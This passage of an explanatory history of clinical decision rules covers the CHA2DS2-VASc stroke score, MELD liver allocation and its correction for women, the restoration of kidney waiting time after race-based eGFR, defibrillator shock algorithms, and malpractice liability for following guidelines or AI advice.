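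These trials tested only the reminder, not the score's whole influence, because doctors in the comparison groups worked under the same guidelines and, in England, the same payments. No trial has compared a health system that uses the score with one that doesn't. Most likely, the newer drugs did the most to increase prescribing, while the guidelines defined who should be offered them and stopped doctors from treating aspirin as an adequate substitute.

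### A choice hidden in the threshold

Critics of the score argue that patients should decide how many serious bleeds are worth risking to prevent a stroke. A guideline that recommends treatment at 2 points makes that decision for them, and they see only a number. A man of 64 with high blood pressure has 1 point, and when he turns 65 he has 2. European advice then changes from considering an anticoagulant to recommending one, although his risk is practically the same as the day before.

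People weigh these harms differently. P. J. Devereaux and colleagues (2001) asked 61 physicians and 61 people at risk of atrial fibrillation how many additional bleeds they would accept among 100 patients over two years in return for warfarin's protection against stroke. The patients would accept about 17 on average and the physicians about 10, and individuals varied widely. A low threshold therefore probably suits the average patient better than doctors' caution did. It is less suitable for a patient who fears bleeding more than most, and that patient depends on the doctor to say there is a choice. Medicare's rule for the closure device requires such a conversation. The British payments only allow for a refusal, and a doctor paid for prescribing has little reason to invite a refusal.

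The other complaint is that guideline writers passed over more accurate models. *Biomarker-Based Model for Prediction of Ischemic Stroke in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* compared three scores in the same patients. CHA2DS2-VASc had a c-statistic of 0.614. ATRIA, another score that uses clinical findings, reached 0.632, and the ABC score, which adds blood tests for signs of strain on the heart, reached 0.667.

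Defenders of CHA2DS2-VASc reply that such differences are too small to matter. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* notes that the many scores published over 15 years rank patients about equally well, and that guidelines chose this one because it reliably identifies people at low risk. A doctor can add it up during a consultation without a computer or laboratory. Because nearly everyone uses it, researchers, auditors and doctors in different hospitals mean the same thing by "high-risk patient".

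A large trial supports the defenders. Oldgren, Hijazi and colleagues (2025), in *Biomarker-Based ABC-AF Risk Scores for Personalized Treatment to Reduce Stroke or Death*, randomly assigned 3,933 patients to usual care or to care in which doctors received their ABC risks of stroke and bleeding and treatment suggestions. Each year, 3.2% of patients in the ABC group had a stroke or died, compared with 2.7% in usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers stopped enrolling early because deaths seemed higher in the ABC group among patients with CHA2DS2-VASc scores of 3 or more.

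The better score could do little to help, because 93% of patients in usual care were already taking an anticoagulant, as were 98% in the ABC group. For the same reason, the weakness of CHA2DS2-VASc does less harm than its c-statistic suggests. About four in five of Shah's American patients had at least 2 points. A rule that recommends treatment for so many people mainly identifies the few who can do without it, and a better ranking of everyone else would change few prescriptions. The complaint about the threshold is harder to answer, since a guideline panel could adjust it to local stroke rates without changing the score.

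### Revising the score without improving it

The European panel dropped the sex point in 2024 because including gender "complicates clinical practice", as quoted in *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA*. The panel was also concerned that the point did not account for people who are non-binary or transgender, according to *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, which adds that the change rested on expert consensus, the lowest grade of evidence. The panel did not argue that the change would predict strokes much better, and it recommended CHA2DS2-VA only where no locally validated alternative exists.

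Removing the sex point hardly changed the score's accuracy. In the British records, the c-statistics were similar with and without it, although by another measure the new version sorted patients somewhat less well in most later years. The Finnish researchers found marginal differences that favoured the new version by the end of their study, but they doubted that patients would notice any benefit.

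Removing the sex point does not change which women European guidelines firmly recommend for treatment, because the threshold for women also fell by one point. Some researchers still worry that fewer women will be recommended treatment. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* examined people with atrial fibrillation who had already had a stroke. Without the sex point, 11 of 81 women scored 1 or less, compared with 1 of 80 men, and so fell below the level at which European guidelines recommend treatment. But those 11 women would have scored at most 2 with the sex point, and the previous European guidelines required 3 for a firm recommendation in women. The change would matter in Britain, where the threshold is 2 for both sexes.

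American guideline writers reduced the score's authority in a different way. The 2023 guideline bases treatment on the estimated yearly risk of stroke, and Cleveland Clinic's *Atrial fibrillation guideline introduces stage based classification* reports that its writers acknowledge the limitations of CHA2DS2-VASc and let doctors use other scores. The American quality measures of August 2026 also accept other validated scores, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. American doctors therefore have to use a score, but it no longer has to be CHA2DS2-VASc unless Medicare is paying for a closure device.

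In late 2026, both guidelines still tell doctors only to consider an anticoagulant for patients at intermediate risk. Until that August, no randomised trial had compared a newer anticoagulant with none in this group. SINGLE-AF then did so in 1,803 South Korean patients, men with 1 CHA2DS2-VASc point and women with 2. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported that over two years, 0.5% of those taking a newer anticoagulant had a stroke, another clot or a major bleed, or died of heart disease, compared with 1.5% of those taking none. Doctors would have to treat about 100 such patients for two years to prevent one of these events.

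The result favours treatment, but it depends on very few events. The American College of Cardiology's *SINGLE-AF* (2026) reports 3 strokes with the drugs and 10 without. According to touchCARDIO, the cardiologist Isabelle Van Gelder cautioned that most of the strokes were not disabling and that two of those in the treated group were bleeds in the brain. She was unsure whether the finding applies to older patients, women or Europeans. The trial's lead investigator, Boyoung Joung, suggested using the finding to inform guidelines and reimbursement.

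Other recent trials suggest that doctors have applied the score too widely. Cardiologists can often stop atrial fibrillation with ablation, which destroys the small areas of heart tissue that trigger it. Guidelines still recommend lifelong anticoagulants afterwards for patients with 2 or 3 points, though NEJM Clinician notes that few data support this. The American College of Cardiology's *ALONE-AF, CUVIA-PRR and BEAT-PAROX-AF Hot Line Trials Offer New Data* (2025) reports on a South Korean trial of 840 patients who had been free of the arrhythmia for a year. Those who stopped the drugs had fewer strokes, other clots and major bleeds combined than those who continued. A second trial, in 1,300 patients, found no significant difference in strokes and other clots between rivaroxaban and aspirin. The score counts age, blood pressure and past illness, but not whether the heart still beats irregularly,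 so a successful ablation doesn't lower it.

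## Where the score decides: livers and defibrillators

A doctor can disregard CHA2DS2-VASc and a patient can refuse the anticoagulant, but neither has much say in who gets the next liver. When a liver becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the compatible patients, largely by a score called MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), and the hospital treating the top-ranked patient gets the first offer. A doctor who thinks the score is wrong about a patient can only make a formal appeal.

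An automated external defibrillator, the device on the walls of airports and gyms, has as much authority over whether to shock a patient. If it detects no heart rhythm that a shock could correct, it doesn't charge, and the user can't give a shock.

### A queue that doctors could influence

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the American waiting list under federal supervision. Before 2002, it put most patients with chronic liver disease into one of three broad categories, and within a category the patients who had waited longest generally came first. Waiting time had little to do with a patient's risk of dying, and ranking patients by it rewarded doctors for listing them early.

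The categories depended on an older score that includes fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by liver failure. Doctors grade both by judgment, and Dogan and Gurakar (2015), in *Liver Transplantation Update*, describe the system as open to manipulation. In 2003, three Chicago hospitals settled federal claims that they had exaggerated how ill some patients were in the late 1990s to get them livers sooner. Even an honest doctor had a reason to grade generously, because doing so helped a patient the doctor knew at the expense of a stranger at another hospital.

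A US health department rule (Federal Register, 1998) required the OPTN to define "objective and measurable medical criteria" for listing patients. The amended rule (Federal Register, 1999) also called for standard criteria for medical status and for policies that favour the most urgent suitable patients. In it, the department said it did not intend to interfere with health professionals' discretion. Doctors still decide whether to list a patient and whether to accept a particular liver, but they have lost most of their influence over who comes first.

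### The formula and two patients

The OPTN adopted a score that researchers had built for another purpose. According to *The Impact of the MELD Score on Liver Transplant Allocation and Results*, MELD was introduced in 2000 to predict three-month survival after a procedure that diverts blood around a scarred liver. A 2001 study validated it in other patients with advanced liver disease, and on 27 February 2002 the OPTN began using it to order the transplant waiting list.

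The score uses three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver removes, the INR measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine reflects kidney function:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

The result is rounded and runs from 6 to 40. If a man and a woman have livers and kidneys that work about equally well, but the woman has less muscle, her creatinine is lower because creatinine comes from muscle.

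| | Man | Points | Woman | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | 4.0 | 5.24 | 4.0 | 5.24 |
| INR | 1.8 | 6.58 | 1.8 | 6.58 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.5 | 3.88 | 1.2 | 1.74 |
| Constant | | 6.43 | | 6.43 |
| **MELD** | | **22** | | **20** |

The man ranks higher, even if the woman has waited two years longer. Her doctor can't change this by describing how ill she looks.

### Deaths on the waiting list

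The American waiting list shrank by 6% after the change, probably in part because early listing no longer earned priority. *The Optimum Level of MELD to Minimize the Mortality* cites a 3.5% fall in deaths on the list and no change in early survival after transplant, even though sicker patients were receiving the livers. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Liver allocation system lowers death rates* (2007) also reports fewer deaths. But the death rate had been falling for years, from 225 per 1,000 patient-years in 1994 to 124 in 2003, and surgeons were doing more transplants, so MELD probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

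Germany adopted MELD in 2006, with conflicting results. At one centre described in *Experience Since MELD Implementation*, deaths on the waiting list fell from 18% to 10% in a year. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* reports that nationally the ratio of deaths to active patients nearly doubled over a longer period. At a Berlin hospital, five-year survival after transplant fell from 79.9% for patients treated in 2005 to 60.3% for those treated in 2012. MELD ranks patients but doesn't increase the supply of livers, and the number of transplants there had halved, from 139 a year to 68. The recipients were also sicker.

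The German figures also show the drawback of giving livers to the sickest patients first, since some of them will die even with a transplant. Britain chose a different rule in 2018. It ranks most patients by a "transplant benefit score" that takes account of both donor and recipient, according to *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation*.

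### Judgment returns through exception points

Some patients need a liver urgently even though their blood tests look fairly good. The most common example is patients with liver cancer, which can spread too far for a transplant to help while the liver still works. The OPTN therefore lets doctors request exception points, which replace the calculated score with a higher one.

The OPTN at first set these points too high. In 2002, a patient with a moderate-sized tumour received 29 points, which the OPTN cut to 24 in 2003 and 22 in 2005. *Fair is fair* reports that exceptions steadily raised the scores other patients needed, and that patients with cancer exceptions had better outcomes than the rest. It also cites a study of nearly 79,000 patients in which exceptions were most common in regions where livers were least scarce, so need alone can't explain how doctors used them.

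Regional boards of doctors originally judged the requests, and their standards differed. A single National Liver Review Board replaced them in May 2019. Although exceptions exist to allow for individual judgment, most exception scores are now set by a formula based on the median score of recent recipients in the area. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, updates that median twice a year (HRSA, 2026).

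According to *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025), 17.0% of liver recipients aged 12 and over had an exception in the year to July 2023, and 15.2% had one in the following year. About two-thirds of the later group had exceptions for cancer. Patients with exceptions for other reasons received livers at a rate of 168 per 100 patient-years of waiting, compared with 115 for patients without an exception, so a successful appeal is a large advantage.

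### Correcting the score for women

MELD put women at a disadvantage because it relied on creatinine. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* says MELD created a gap between the sexes that had not existed before. Other evidence suggests that it widened an existing one. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites American figures in which women's transplant rate was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards. In Germany, *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* found a gap of 11% before MELD and 23% after. Exceptions added to women's disadvantage there because they went more often to men.

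Researchers had reported the American gap by 2008, but the correction, MELD 3.0, did not take effect until July 2023. It adds 1.33 points for women, includes albumin (a protein the liver makes), limits the effect of very high creatinine and changes the other weights. If the man and woman in the example have normal sodium and albumin, he still scores 22 and she now scores 21. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* reports that the new version ranks patients only slightly better overall, with a c-statistic of 0.869, up from 0.862.

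Two studies compared the year before the change with the year after. Plasencia's figures cover everyone on the waiting list, while UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025) covers 90 days of follow-up for newly listed adults without exceptions.

| | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 patient-years (Plasencia) | 78.7 → 112.0 | 92.4 → 108.9 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 patient-years (Plasencia) | 19.5 → 20.6 | 16.9 → 17.2 |
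| Transplant within 90 days (UPMC) | 46.0% → 50.6% | 51.7% → 53.8% |
| Survival at 90 days (UPMC) | 91.5% → 92.1% | 93.6% → 93.2% |

Women gained access to transplants, but those still waiting remained more likely than men to die or become too sick for one. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, call MELD 3.0 a failure for this reason. That is too harsh, since the gap between men and women in 180-day survival narrowed from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points in their data.

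A more serious doubt is whether the gains will last. *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0* (Tanaka, Shane and Lai, 2025) found that women's advantage from the change shrank over the following months. Before the change, adjusting for height eliminated the difference in transplant rates between the sexes. A small person can't safely receive many of the livers that become available, and a better estimate of her risk of death doesn't alter that. The OPTN could give short patients extra points, but the reason would be fairness, not a more accurate prediction.

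### Giving back time on the kidney list

Waiting time still matters greatly in allocating kidneys. Patients not yet on dialysis start to accumulate it when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, on a scale where healthy young adults score around 100. Until recently, a common formula multiplied the estimate by about 1.16 if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got 20.9, and had to wait for their kidneys to deteriorate further before they could start accumulating time.

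The OPTN banned race-inclusive formulas for estimating kidney function (eGFR) for new listings in 2022. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* explains that from January 2023, hospitals also had to check their lists and backdate the waiting times of Black patients whom the formulas had delayed. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients and no significant change for other patients.

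The remedy depended on old laboratory results. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 eligible patients at one hospital, of whom 109 regained waiting time, 104 lacked the necessary records, and nine had died.

A formula applied to everyone repeats its error in every case, and the liver and kidney errors lasted for years. But the OPTN could recalculate the waiting time each kidney patient should have had, because it knew how the formula had treated race. If thousands of doctors had each underestimated Black patients' need by a different amount, nobody could have worked out how much waiting time to restore.

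### A device that can refuse a shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's main chambers quiver and pump no blood. A shock can restore a normal rhythm, but *Rhythm Analysis during Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that survival drops by 10% to 12% for every minute the shock is delayed without CPR. An ambulance usually takes several minutes to arrive, and few bystanders can read a heart tracing.

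The bystander sticks two pads on the person's chest, and software classifies the heart rhythm. If a shock could help, the defibrillator charges and tells the user to press a button, or on some models gives the shock automatically. The user can choose not to press the button but can't give a shock the software hasn't recommended.

Designers of the ankle rules accepted many needless X-rays to avoid missing a fracture, but designers of defibrillators accept some missed rhythms to avoid needless shocks, which could stop a working heart. A device that misses a treatable rhythm will check again about two minutes later. *A review of progress and an advanced method for shock advice algorithms* gives the American Heart Association's minimum standards as 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, with 99% specificity required for normal rhythms. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated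 Analyze Whilst Compressing* reports that one device had a sensitivity of 94.9% and a specificity of at least 99.3% in real cardiac arrests.

Unlike most of the rules in this history, the defibrillator also improved survival in a large randomised trial. Alfred Hallstrom and colleagues reported the trial in 2004. It covered 993 places such as shopping centres and apartment blocks, where volunteers learned either CPR alone or CPR with a defibrillator. Thirty people survived cardiac arrest in the places with defibrillators and 15 in the others. Volunteers gave no inappropriate shocks.

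Training may not be essential. Sherry Caffrey and colleagues (2002) described 11 people whom bystanders resuscitated at Chicago's airports. In six cases the rescuers had never used or trained on a defibrillator, although three of those rescuers had medical degrees.

A defibrillator's accuracy did not help when nobody was there to use it. Gust Bardy and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 7,001 people who had survived a heart attack to groups with or without a defibrillator at home. About 6.5% died in each group. Relatives used the device on only 32 people, four of whom survived.

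American law encourages bystanders to trust the device. By 2001, every state had passed a law on public defibrillators, and the federal Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000 filled gaps in the states' protection for users. The act shields people who use a defibrillator in an apparent emergency from lawsuits over resulting harm, unless they are grossly negligent or reckless. It doesn't protect health professionals acting in the course of their work.

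### Which conditions were necessary

Liver allocation and public defibrillation suggest four conditions for handing a decision to a rule: a scarce resource whose allocation must be justified to the public, no expert on the scene, an outcome that researchers can measure, and a body that can revise the rule. Two earlier cases help test these conditions. APACHE did not gain authority over bedside treatment, while Ontario's old backboard protocol left paramedics almost no discretion.

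| | Livers | Public defibrillators | APACHE at the bedside | Ontario backboards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rule decide? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scarcity | Yes | No | Usually not | No |
| No expert present | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Tested against a measured outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A body able to revise the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both cases lack a person whom others would accept as the judge. Scarcity is not necessary for a score to decide, since a shock for one person takes nothing from another. A score can also decide when experts are available. Every patient waiting for a liver has a specialist, but each specialist has a patient to promote, so none of them can credibly rank the whole list. In hospitals, staff trained to read the tracing often use manual defibrillators and decide on the shock themselves.

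A rule can also gain authority without a measured outcome. The backboard protocol had little evidence behind it, and before 2002 waiting time helped to order the liver list although it did not predict death. Measuring outcomes still matters for correcting a rule. Without counts of transplants and deaths by sex, the OPTN would not have known that MELD needed correcting.

All four rules had a body that could revise them, so that can't explain why APACHE failed. Control over the means of acting explains more. The OPTN controls who is offered a liver and the defibrillator controls the current, whereas intensive care doctors could continue treatment whatever APACHE predicted. In the Canadian head-injury trial, radiology departments formally had such control but lacked it in practice.

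Four cases can't prove that these two conditions, control over the action and the lack of an acceptable human judge, are always necessary. Neither requires the rule to be accurate. The pandemic plans for rationing ventilators could have met both conditions using SOFA, despite its poor accuracy in COVID-19.

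## Liability: when following or ignoring a rule is negligent

Doctors who control a patient's treatment can follow or ignore a rule, but if the patient comes to harm, they may have to defend either choice in court. Negligence law could therefore make doctors more or less likely to follow rules, and many doctors believe it makes them less likely to.

### Custom sets the standard

A patient who sues for malpractice has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual harm. Disputes about rules are mostly about the breach. The court compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, which is what the law expects of a reasonably competent clinician. Most American states take this standard mainly from custom, meaning what doctors in the same specialty normally do in similar circumstances (Mello 2001, *Of Swords and Shields*). English courts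 have similarly asked since 1957 whether a responsible body of medical opinion supports what the doctor did, though judges may reject an opinion that is illogical.

Other industries can't rely on custom to the same extent. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a new device.

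Courts have rarely found doctors negligent for following their profession's normal practice. The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case about a woman whose sight was badly damaged by glaucoma. Her ophthalmologists had treated her for nine years without testing her for it, because the disease is very rare in patients under 40 and ophthalmologists did not normally test them. The Washington Supreme Court still found the defendants negligent, since the test was cheap and easy and could have prevented much of the harm. Legislators passed a law to restore the old standard, but the state's courts interpreted it narrowly.

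A standard based on custom can make it legally risky to follow a new rule that recommends doing less. Where doctors X-ray nearly every injured ankle, the first doctor to follow the Ottawa rules departs from custom. If she misses a fracture, the patient's lawyer can call colleagues to testify that they would have ordered the X-ray. Once most of her colleagues use the rules, the same decision is customary and much easier to defend. The reasoning in *Helling* could help the patient both before and after that change, because an ankle X-ray, like the test in that case, is cheap and easy.

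### Guidelines as evidence for either side

A published guideline is hearsay because it was written outside the courtroom and the other side can't cross-examine its writers. American courts usually admit guidelines under an exception for authoritative medical texts, normally only if an expert witness vouches for them. Jurors then weigh the guideline with the other evidence, and it seldom settles the case alone. Mello writes that when a patient suing a doctor relies on a guideline, many courts have presumed that it sets the standard of care unless the doctor shows that it did not apply.

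*The Role of Practice Guidelines in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Mackey and Liang, 2011) describes a case in which a guideline protected the doctor. A Tennessee cardiologist gave a man with chest pain an X-ray, an ECG and an exercise test and decided he did not need to stay in hospital. The man died at home three hours later, and his widow sued. The cardiologist won, largely because of guidelines from two American heart organisations, and an appeal court upheld the decision.

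Juries can also favour local custom over a guideline. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) cites a trial in which the jury rejected several national guidelines that advised caution about PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. The doctor, Daniel Merenstein, described the trial in *JAMA* in 2004. As a trainee, he had discussed the test's advantages and drawbacks with a 53-year-old man and had not ordered it. The man later proved to have incurable cancer. Local doctors testified that they ordered the test without that discussion. The jury cleared Merenstein but held his training programme liable for $1 million.

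Guidelines from insurers carry less weight in court than those from medical societies. In a 1986 California case that Mello describes, the state's Medicaid programme agreed to pay for only some of the hospital days that a patient's doctors requested after surgery. The doctors discharged her, and she later lost her leg. The court warned that a doctor who complies without protest can't blame the insurer for the result. An insurer's payment rules can thus control what doctors do without protecting them from lawsuits.

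According to Mello, Andrew Hyams and colleagues made the most reliable count of how often each side uses guidelines in malpractice claims. They reviewed 259 claims at two malpractice insurers in the 1990s and found that guidelines played a part in only 17. Patients used them to accuse the doctor in 12 of these, doctors used them as a defence in four, and the researchers could not classify the last one.

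These figures, which make guidelines look three times as dangerous to doctors as they are useful, leave out patients who never sued because the doctor had followed a guideline. Hyams's group also surveyed 578 lawyers. Of those who represented patients, 31% said a guideline had influenced a decision to bring a case in the past year, and 26% said one had influenced a decision to turn one down. By that measure, guidelines prevent lawsuits against doctors nearly as often as they encourage them.

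### Maine's legal shield

In 1990, Maine's legislature tried to make guidelines safer for doctors to follow by letting those in four specialties use compliance with state-approved guidelines as a complete defence to malpractice claims. It also barred patients from using the same guidelines against those doctors. Patients could still argue that a guideline did not apply or that the doctor had not followed it. One guideline told emergency doctors when they could skip neck X-rays, nearly a decade before the Canadian C-Spine Rule. *Maine shields physicians from malpractice charges* reports that at least 90% of eligible doctors in each specialty enrolled.

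The shield took effect in 1992 but changed little that could be measured. Mello reports that a study of obstetrics found no significant fall in caesarean sections attributable to the project. Few of the doctors surveyed thought the guidelines had changed defensive medicine, the ordering of tests or treatment mainly to avoid a lawsuit. Mello found reports of only one case in which a doctor had used the defence by late 1997. Supporters of the project later counted no cases in which it was used in court. The law lapsed around 2000.

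One reason is that the guidelines covered only about 3% to 4% of medical practice, according to an estimate Mello cites. Another is that insurers and defence lawyers usually choose how to defend a case, and Maine's lawyers distrusted the new method. They worried that jurors would dislike a doctor who seemed to practise from a checklist, so they preferred to present their clients as thoughtful clinicians using their experience.

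Wider coverage might not have helped much. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) examined 266 closed claims in Oregon and estimated that a similar shield would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in 1% of them. Most claims evidently do not depend on whether the doctor followed a guideline.

### A new restatement of the law

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called restatements. They don't bind courts, but judges often follow them. In 2024 the institute's members approved the first restatement on medical malpractice. The final text was still in preparation in August 2026, according to the institute's *Torts* project page.

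The restatement defines the standard of care as what similar clinicians regard as competent. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) see this as a move away from custom and an opportunity to bring evidence-based medicine into malpractice law. They expect many courts to keep relying on prevailing practice for now. The difference between customary and competent care could matter for a rule that recommends doing less. Even if most doctors still X-ray every ankle, they may agree that a colleague who follows the Ottawa rules is competent.

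The restatement also lets a doctor use compliance with a relevant, authoritative guideline as sufficient, though not conclusive, evidence that he met the standard of care. Hall, one of its three main drafters, gives the example of a woman at low risk of breast cancer whose doctor tells her that she doesn't need annual mammograms. Twenty months after her last mammogram, she learns that she has advanced cancer. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent expert panel, recommends screening every two years. If the woman's expert witness says that she should have been screened every year, the doctor can answer with the panel's recommendation and doesn't need his own expert on that point.

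Now suppose the woman has no expert and relies only on the American Cancer Society's advice, which in Hall's example is to screen every year. Under the restatement, a jury could not find the doctor negligent on that advice alone. *A Bridge Too Far*, by Stewart and Peck (2025), two lawyers who represent patients, objects to this unequal treatment. Hall replies that it follows from what each side has to show. Medicine often allows several acceptable approaches, so following one suggests competence, but departing from one is weak evidence of negligence.

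Hall's logic is sound, but it assumes that courts can recognise an authoritative guideline. Stewart and Peck argue that many guidelines conflict with each other or come from groups with something to gain. Hall answers that experts hired by lawyers have the same faults, and that patients can still use their own experts to challenge a guideline. The practical change may be small in any case, because somebody will usually have to explain to the jury how the guideline applies, according to the restatement's commentary.

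### Does fear of lawsuits keep doctors from using rules?

Doctors say they fear lawsuits. In a survey that David Studdert and colleagues published in 2005, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania physicians in high-risk specialties said they practised defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% said they had used imaging that the patient did not need. In the surveys about the ankle rules, doctors also gave fear of lawsuits as a reason for ordering X-rays.

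If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for unnecessary tests, doctors should order fewer of them when the law makes lawsuits harder to win. Daniel Waxman and colleagues (2014) studied Texas, Georgia and South Carolina, which had changed the malpractice standard for emergency care from ordinary negligence to gross negligence, which is much harder to prove. They compared 3.8 million emergency visits by Medicare patients in those states and neighbouring ones, before and after the change. Doctors in the three states did not order fewer CT and MRI scans or admit fewer patients. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia and did not fall significantly in the other two.

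Many states have instead capped the damages a patient can win for pain and suffering. *Medical malpractice*, by Mello, Kachalia and Goodell, found little or no evidence that traditional reforms other than these caps significantly affected defensive medicine or liability costs. Later studies of the caps have had conflicting results. Steven Farmer and colleagues (2018) found that after states adopted caps, doctors investigating possible heart disease were 24% less likely to start with an invasive test of the coronary arteries, and did somewhat more stress tests instead. Myungho Paik and colleagues (2017) found that Medicare's spending on doctors' services rose by 4% to 5% after caps.

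A change in the law may not change behaviour if doctors don't feel safer. Emily Carrier and colleagues (2013) linked doctors' survey answers to their Medicare claims and found that those who worried most about malpractice ordered more tests for some common complaints. But the actual legal risk in a doctor's state did not consistently predict testing. Worried doctors may simply be cautious people who would order more tests under any law.

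American military hospitals provide a stronger test, because active-duty patients there can't sue but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits therefore probably causes some unnecessary care, but much less than surveys of doctors imply. Canadians sue their doctors far less often than Americans do, yet Canadian doctors also X-rayed most injured ankles before the Ottawa rules. They then ordered fewer X-rays without any change in the law. In the eight-hospital trial, none of the patients whose fractures were found late had sued.

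Fear of liability may still stop some doctors from deferring to a rule in the cases that worry them most, such as a possible bleed in the brain, which can kill if missed, unlike a broken ankle, where a miss rarely does lasting damage. None of these studies measured whether legal protection makes doctors follow a particular rule. Maine's experiment came closest, and its results give little reason to expect a large effect.

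### What mock jurors think of computers

Maine's lawyers feared that jurors would think less of a doctor who relied on a checklist. Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow (2007) tested a similar idea in four experiments. In the first, students imagined being patients with a possible ankle fracture and read about a doctor who either used a computer aid or worked without one. The other experiments added a scenario about a possible clot in the leg and included 74 patients in a clinic waiting room and 131 medical students as participants. In all four, participants rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability, even when the other doctor's aid came from a prestigious medical centre.

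Those participants judged a doctor's ability, not whether the doctor was negligent. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. In the four versions of the case, a hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

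Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning a more reasonable decision:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
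|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 experiment, potential jurors rated a doctor about 1.2 points more reasonable for following the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave. Giving the standard dose raised the rating by only about 0.7 points. The AI's advice thus mattered more to them than medical custom, the traditional basis of the legal standard. They rated a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice as slightly less reasonable than one who gave five times that dose because the AI recommended it.

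The effect was much smaller in 2023, when agreeing with the AI raised Americans' ratings by about 0.4 points. For the 248 German doctors, agreement mattered mainly when the doctor in the story gave the nonstandard dose. All the groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, but in the later study none clearly distinguished between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story, but the results were similar with everyone included.

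Radiologists face a different problem, because AI can leave a record of an abnormality that they missed. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a story about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Without AI, 56% sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 65% over the cancer. These figures rose to 73% and 79% when an AI system had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. They were 50% and 64% when the AI had missed it too, so the AI's mistake gave the radiologist little clear protection.

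In the brain-bleed case, telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from 73% to 49%. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, quotes a suggestion that people may expect too much of AI, which would make a doctor who contradicts it look worse. Radiologists must often contradict an AI tool that flags many healthy scans, and each disagreement could later become evidence against them.

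The order of work can also affect how jurors judge liability. Penn State reports that in another mock-juror experiment, published in March 2026, judgments of a doctor's liability depended on how AI fitted into the doctor's workflow. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, told Radiology Business that hospitals could use such findings to choose a workflow or decide whether to settle a case. A hospital might then adopt the workflow least likely to make jurors find a doctor liable, whether or not it finds more disease.

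In all these experiments, each participant judged a short hypothetical case alone. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, and most malpractice cases settle before a jury decides them. The results are a better guide to how AI changes the arguments available to each side than to how often doctors would lose.

### Who bears the risk in late 2026

In the United States, the doctor who acts on an AI tool's advice still carries much of the legal risk. Hospitals can also be liable for their employees' mistakes and for choosing or maintaining a tool badly, and patients can sue the tool's maker. Few decided cases show how courts will divide responsibility. In 2024, Mello and Neel Guha reported finding only 51 court decisions about physical injuries involving software of any kind in healthcare, and most did not involve modern AI.

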